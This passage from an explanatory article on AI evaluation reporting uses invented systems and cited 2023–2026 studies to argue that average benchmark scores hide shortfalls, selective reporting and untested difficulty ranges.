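| Mean shortfall with the baseline 4 points lower / higher | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.2 | 1.6 / 3.2 | 0 / 4.8 |
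| Cells clearly below / too close to call / clearly above | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 / 8 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 8 | 6 / 0 / 4 |

A reader can now distinguish B from C, which was impossible from "4 ± 8", and C from D, even though C and D have the same overall mean shortfall of 2.4. B's record looks less secure than a mean shortfall of zero suggests, because eight of its cells are too close to the baseline to tell whether they are above or below it.

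These rows still don't identify the best system for every buyer, because the scores for each task and condition appear only in the table of cells. C scores 8 on tasks 1 to 3 in both conditions, so it is a better choice than A for a buyer who needs only those tasks. D has the most shortfalls of the four, but it scores 16 on task 1 in both conditions, so it is the best choice for a buyer who needs only that task.

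### What developers publish

Researchers have asked for such tables for years. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) objected to aggregate scores and to the lack of access to the results behind them. It recommended releasing a model's result on every test instance, according to an article from the Santa Fe Institute. Co-author Melanie Mitchell conceded in that article that new publishing habits wouldn't be enough, because so much AI development happens in industry.

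Three years later, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) repeated the argument and showed that such releases were feasible with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One analysis grouped 1,000 simple deduction questions, such as what a wolf called Emily is afraid of if wolves are afraid of mice, into three clusters that closely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. The models' results therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name, and an average score for "deduction" would not show that a model failed whenever the answer was "sheep".

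Critics often object that publishing test questions lets developers train on them. The paper suggests delaying release or giving access only to verified researchers. To measure shortfalls, testers could also publish a score for each numbered question and keep the wording private, though nobody else could then investigate why a model failed.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format for results and a public collection covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The format does not require results on individual questions. The collection draws on 31 reporting formats. With each format weighted equally, only 30% of records give the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate, and 23% give the temperature.

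Missing details of this kind can create or hide a shortfall. Published MMLU scores for one model, LLaMA 65B, include both 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers used different software. If the baseline were 55, the first score would be 8.7 points above it and the second 6.2 points below. When Batzner and colleagues reran one benchmark from the same recipe, the software selected different examples, so they could not compare the results question by question.

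Developers publish many averages when they release a model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 rows of language benchmarks for Qwen3.5 and 43 for Kimi K2.5. But developers choose different benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from release posts, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards, then dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results. Even then, they had scores for only 23.3% of the combinations of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

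The empty cells can mislead readers. If C's developer left out tasks 4 and 5 under the shift, C would average 8 with no shortfalls and look better than A.

Official requirements are less specific than the list above. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article doesn't prescribe any measure of shortfall, so an average could satisfy it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by members of an international network of government evaluators, recommends that evaluators give readers enough information to understand and trust the results, but this is non-binding advice on good practice.

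### Is an average enough?

Some people think all this detail is unnecessary for choosing a system, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide some of the best evidence for that view. Two underlying factors explain more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share, and scores on five benchmarks predict a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Most additional scores therefore add little to a general comparison of models.

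They add more to a search for shortfalls. Half of the prediction errors are larger than 3.9 points, which is about the depth of D's failures. The predictions are also unreliable for a model whose pattern of strengths resembles no other model's, and an unexpected failure is most likely to go unnoticed in such a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

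Another objection is that more figures give developers more chances to pick a flattering one. Among the invented systems B, C and D, B has the smallest mean shortfall, C has the highest median and D has the most cells at least 10 points above the baseline, so each developer could truthfully advertise that its system ranks first on one of these measures.

A short fixed format limits this freedom, but it can leave out important information. *CreditAudit* (2026) gives each model its mean score and a grade based on the standard deviation of its scores across prompt templates. A model that does equally badly under every template therefore gets a good grade. The grade boundaries are the quartiles of the tested models' standard deviations, so roughly a quarter of the models get the lowest grade even if all are steady enough to use.

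Oh (2026), in *Position*, answers part of the case for averages. Oh accepts that an average helps people find good models but denies that it justifies calling one of them "state of the art". To test such claims, Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and asked three things about the model with the better average:

- whether its average lead was more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between tasks
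- whether it won on more than 60% of tasks
- whether its lead would survive the removal of the most favourable fifth of the tasks

It failed at least one test in 39% of pairs on the MMLU leaderboard and in 75% on a time-series leaderboard scored by squared error. The figure was about 52% over all the pairs, but below half on four of the ten leaderboards. On MMLU, the failure rates stayed about the same whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57.

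Oh recommends that authors replace "state of the art" with accurate phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" and report win rates and effect sizes. This takes no new experiments and would make overstated claims easier to spot. But Oh's three tests compare models only with each other. A model that is 10 points below a requirement on every task passes all three against a rival that is 20 points below, but is still unfit for use.

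Better wording also doesn't stop developers from choosing which figures to report. To prevent that, they would have to commit to a list of figures before testing and publish the cells, so that anyone could calculate the figures they left out. The average is still the right basis for a decision when gains fully make up for losses, but that is true for few buyers of a dose-checking system.

### Conditions nobody tested

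Even a complete table covers only the tasks and conditions that the testers included. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied one form of this problem in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They estimated how hard each question was in 25 popular benchmarks on a scale from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard), mostly from the results of 12 language models. They then looked for the widest stretch of the scale with no questions in it.

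On eight benchmarks, this gap was at least a tenth of the scale. The widest was 0.217, on AMC23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems. Small benchmarks tend to have wide gaps, but HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, also had a gap of 0.165.

Sun and colleagues proved that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap in difficulty, then in the worst case no test based on that benchmark can detect the improvement better than chance, however many times it is repeated. Swapping the old and new versions of the model gives the same result for declines. Suppose an update lowers a model's success rate from 90% to 40% on questions with difficulties between 0.30 and 0.45, and the benchmark has no questions in that range. The expected score on every benchmark question stays the same, so the measured shortfall from the previous version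 is zero apart from noise. A real decline of that size would probably also affect some easier or harder questions, which would give testers a chance to detect it.

Testers can fill such a gap once they know where it is. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions until their difficulty fell inside the gap. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

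Other gaps are harder to find because they don't lie on any scale the testers have measured. A hospital's next scanner, for example, doesn't fall between two difficulty levels. Testers can at least list the conditions they know about but didn't test, and leave those cells visibly empty. Just one new cell could change the comparison between A and B. If A were a point below the baseline there and B exactly at it, A would no longer dominate B.
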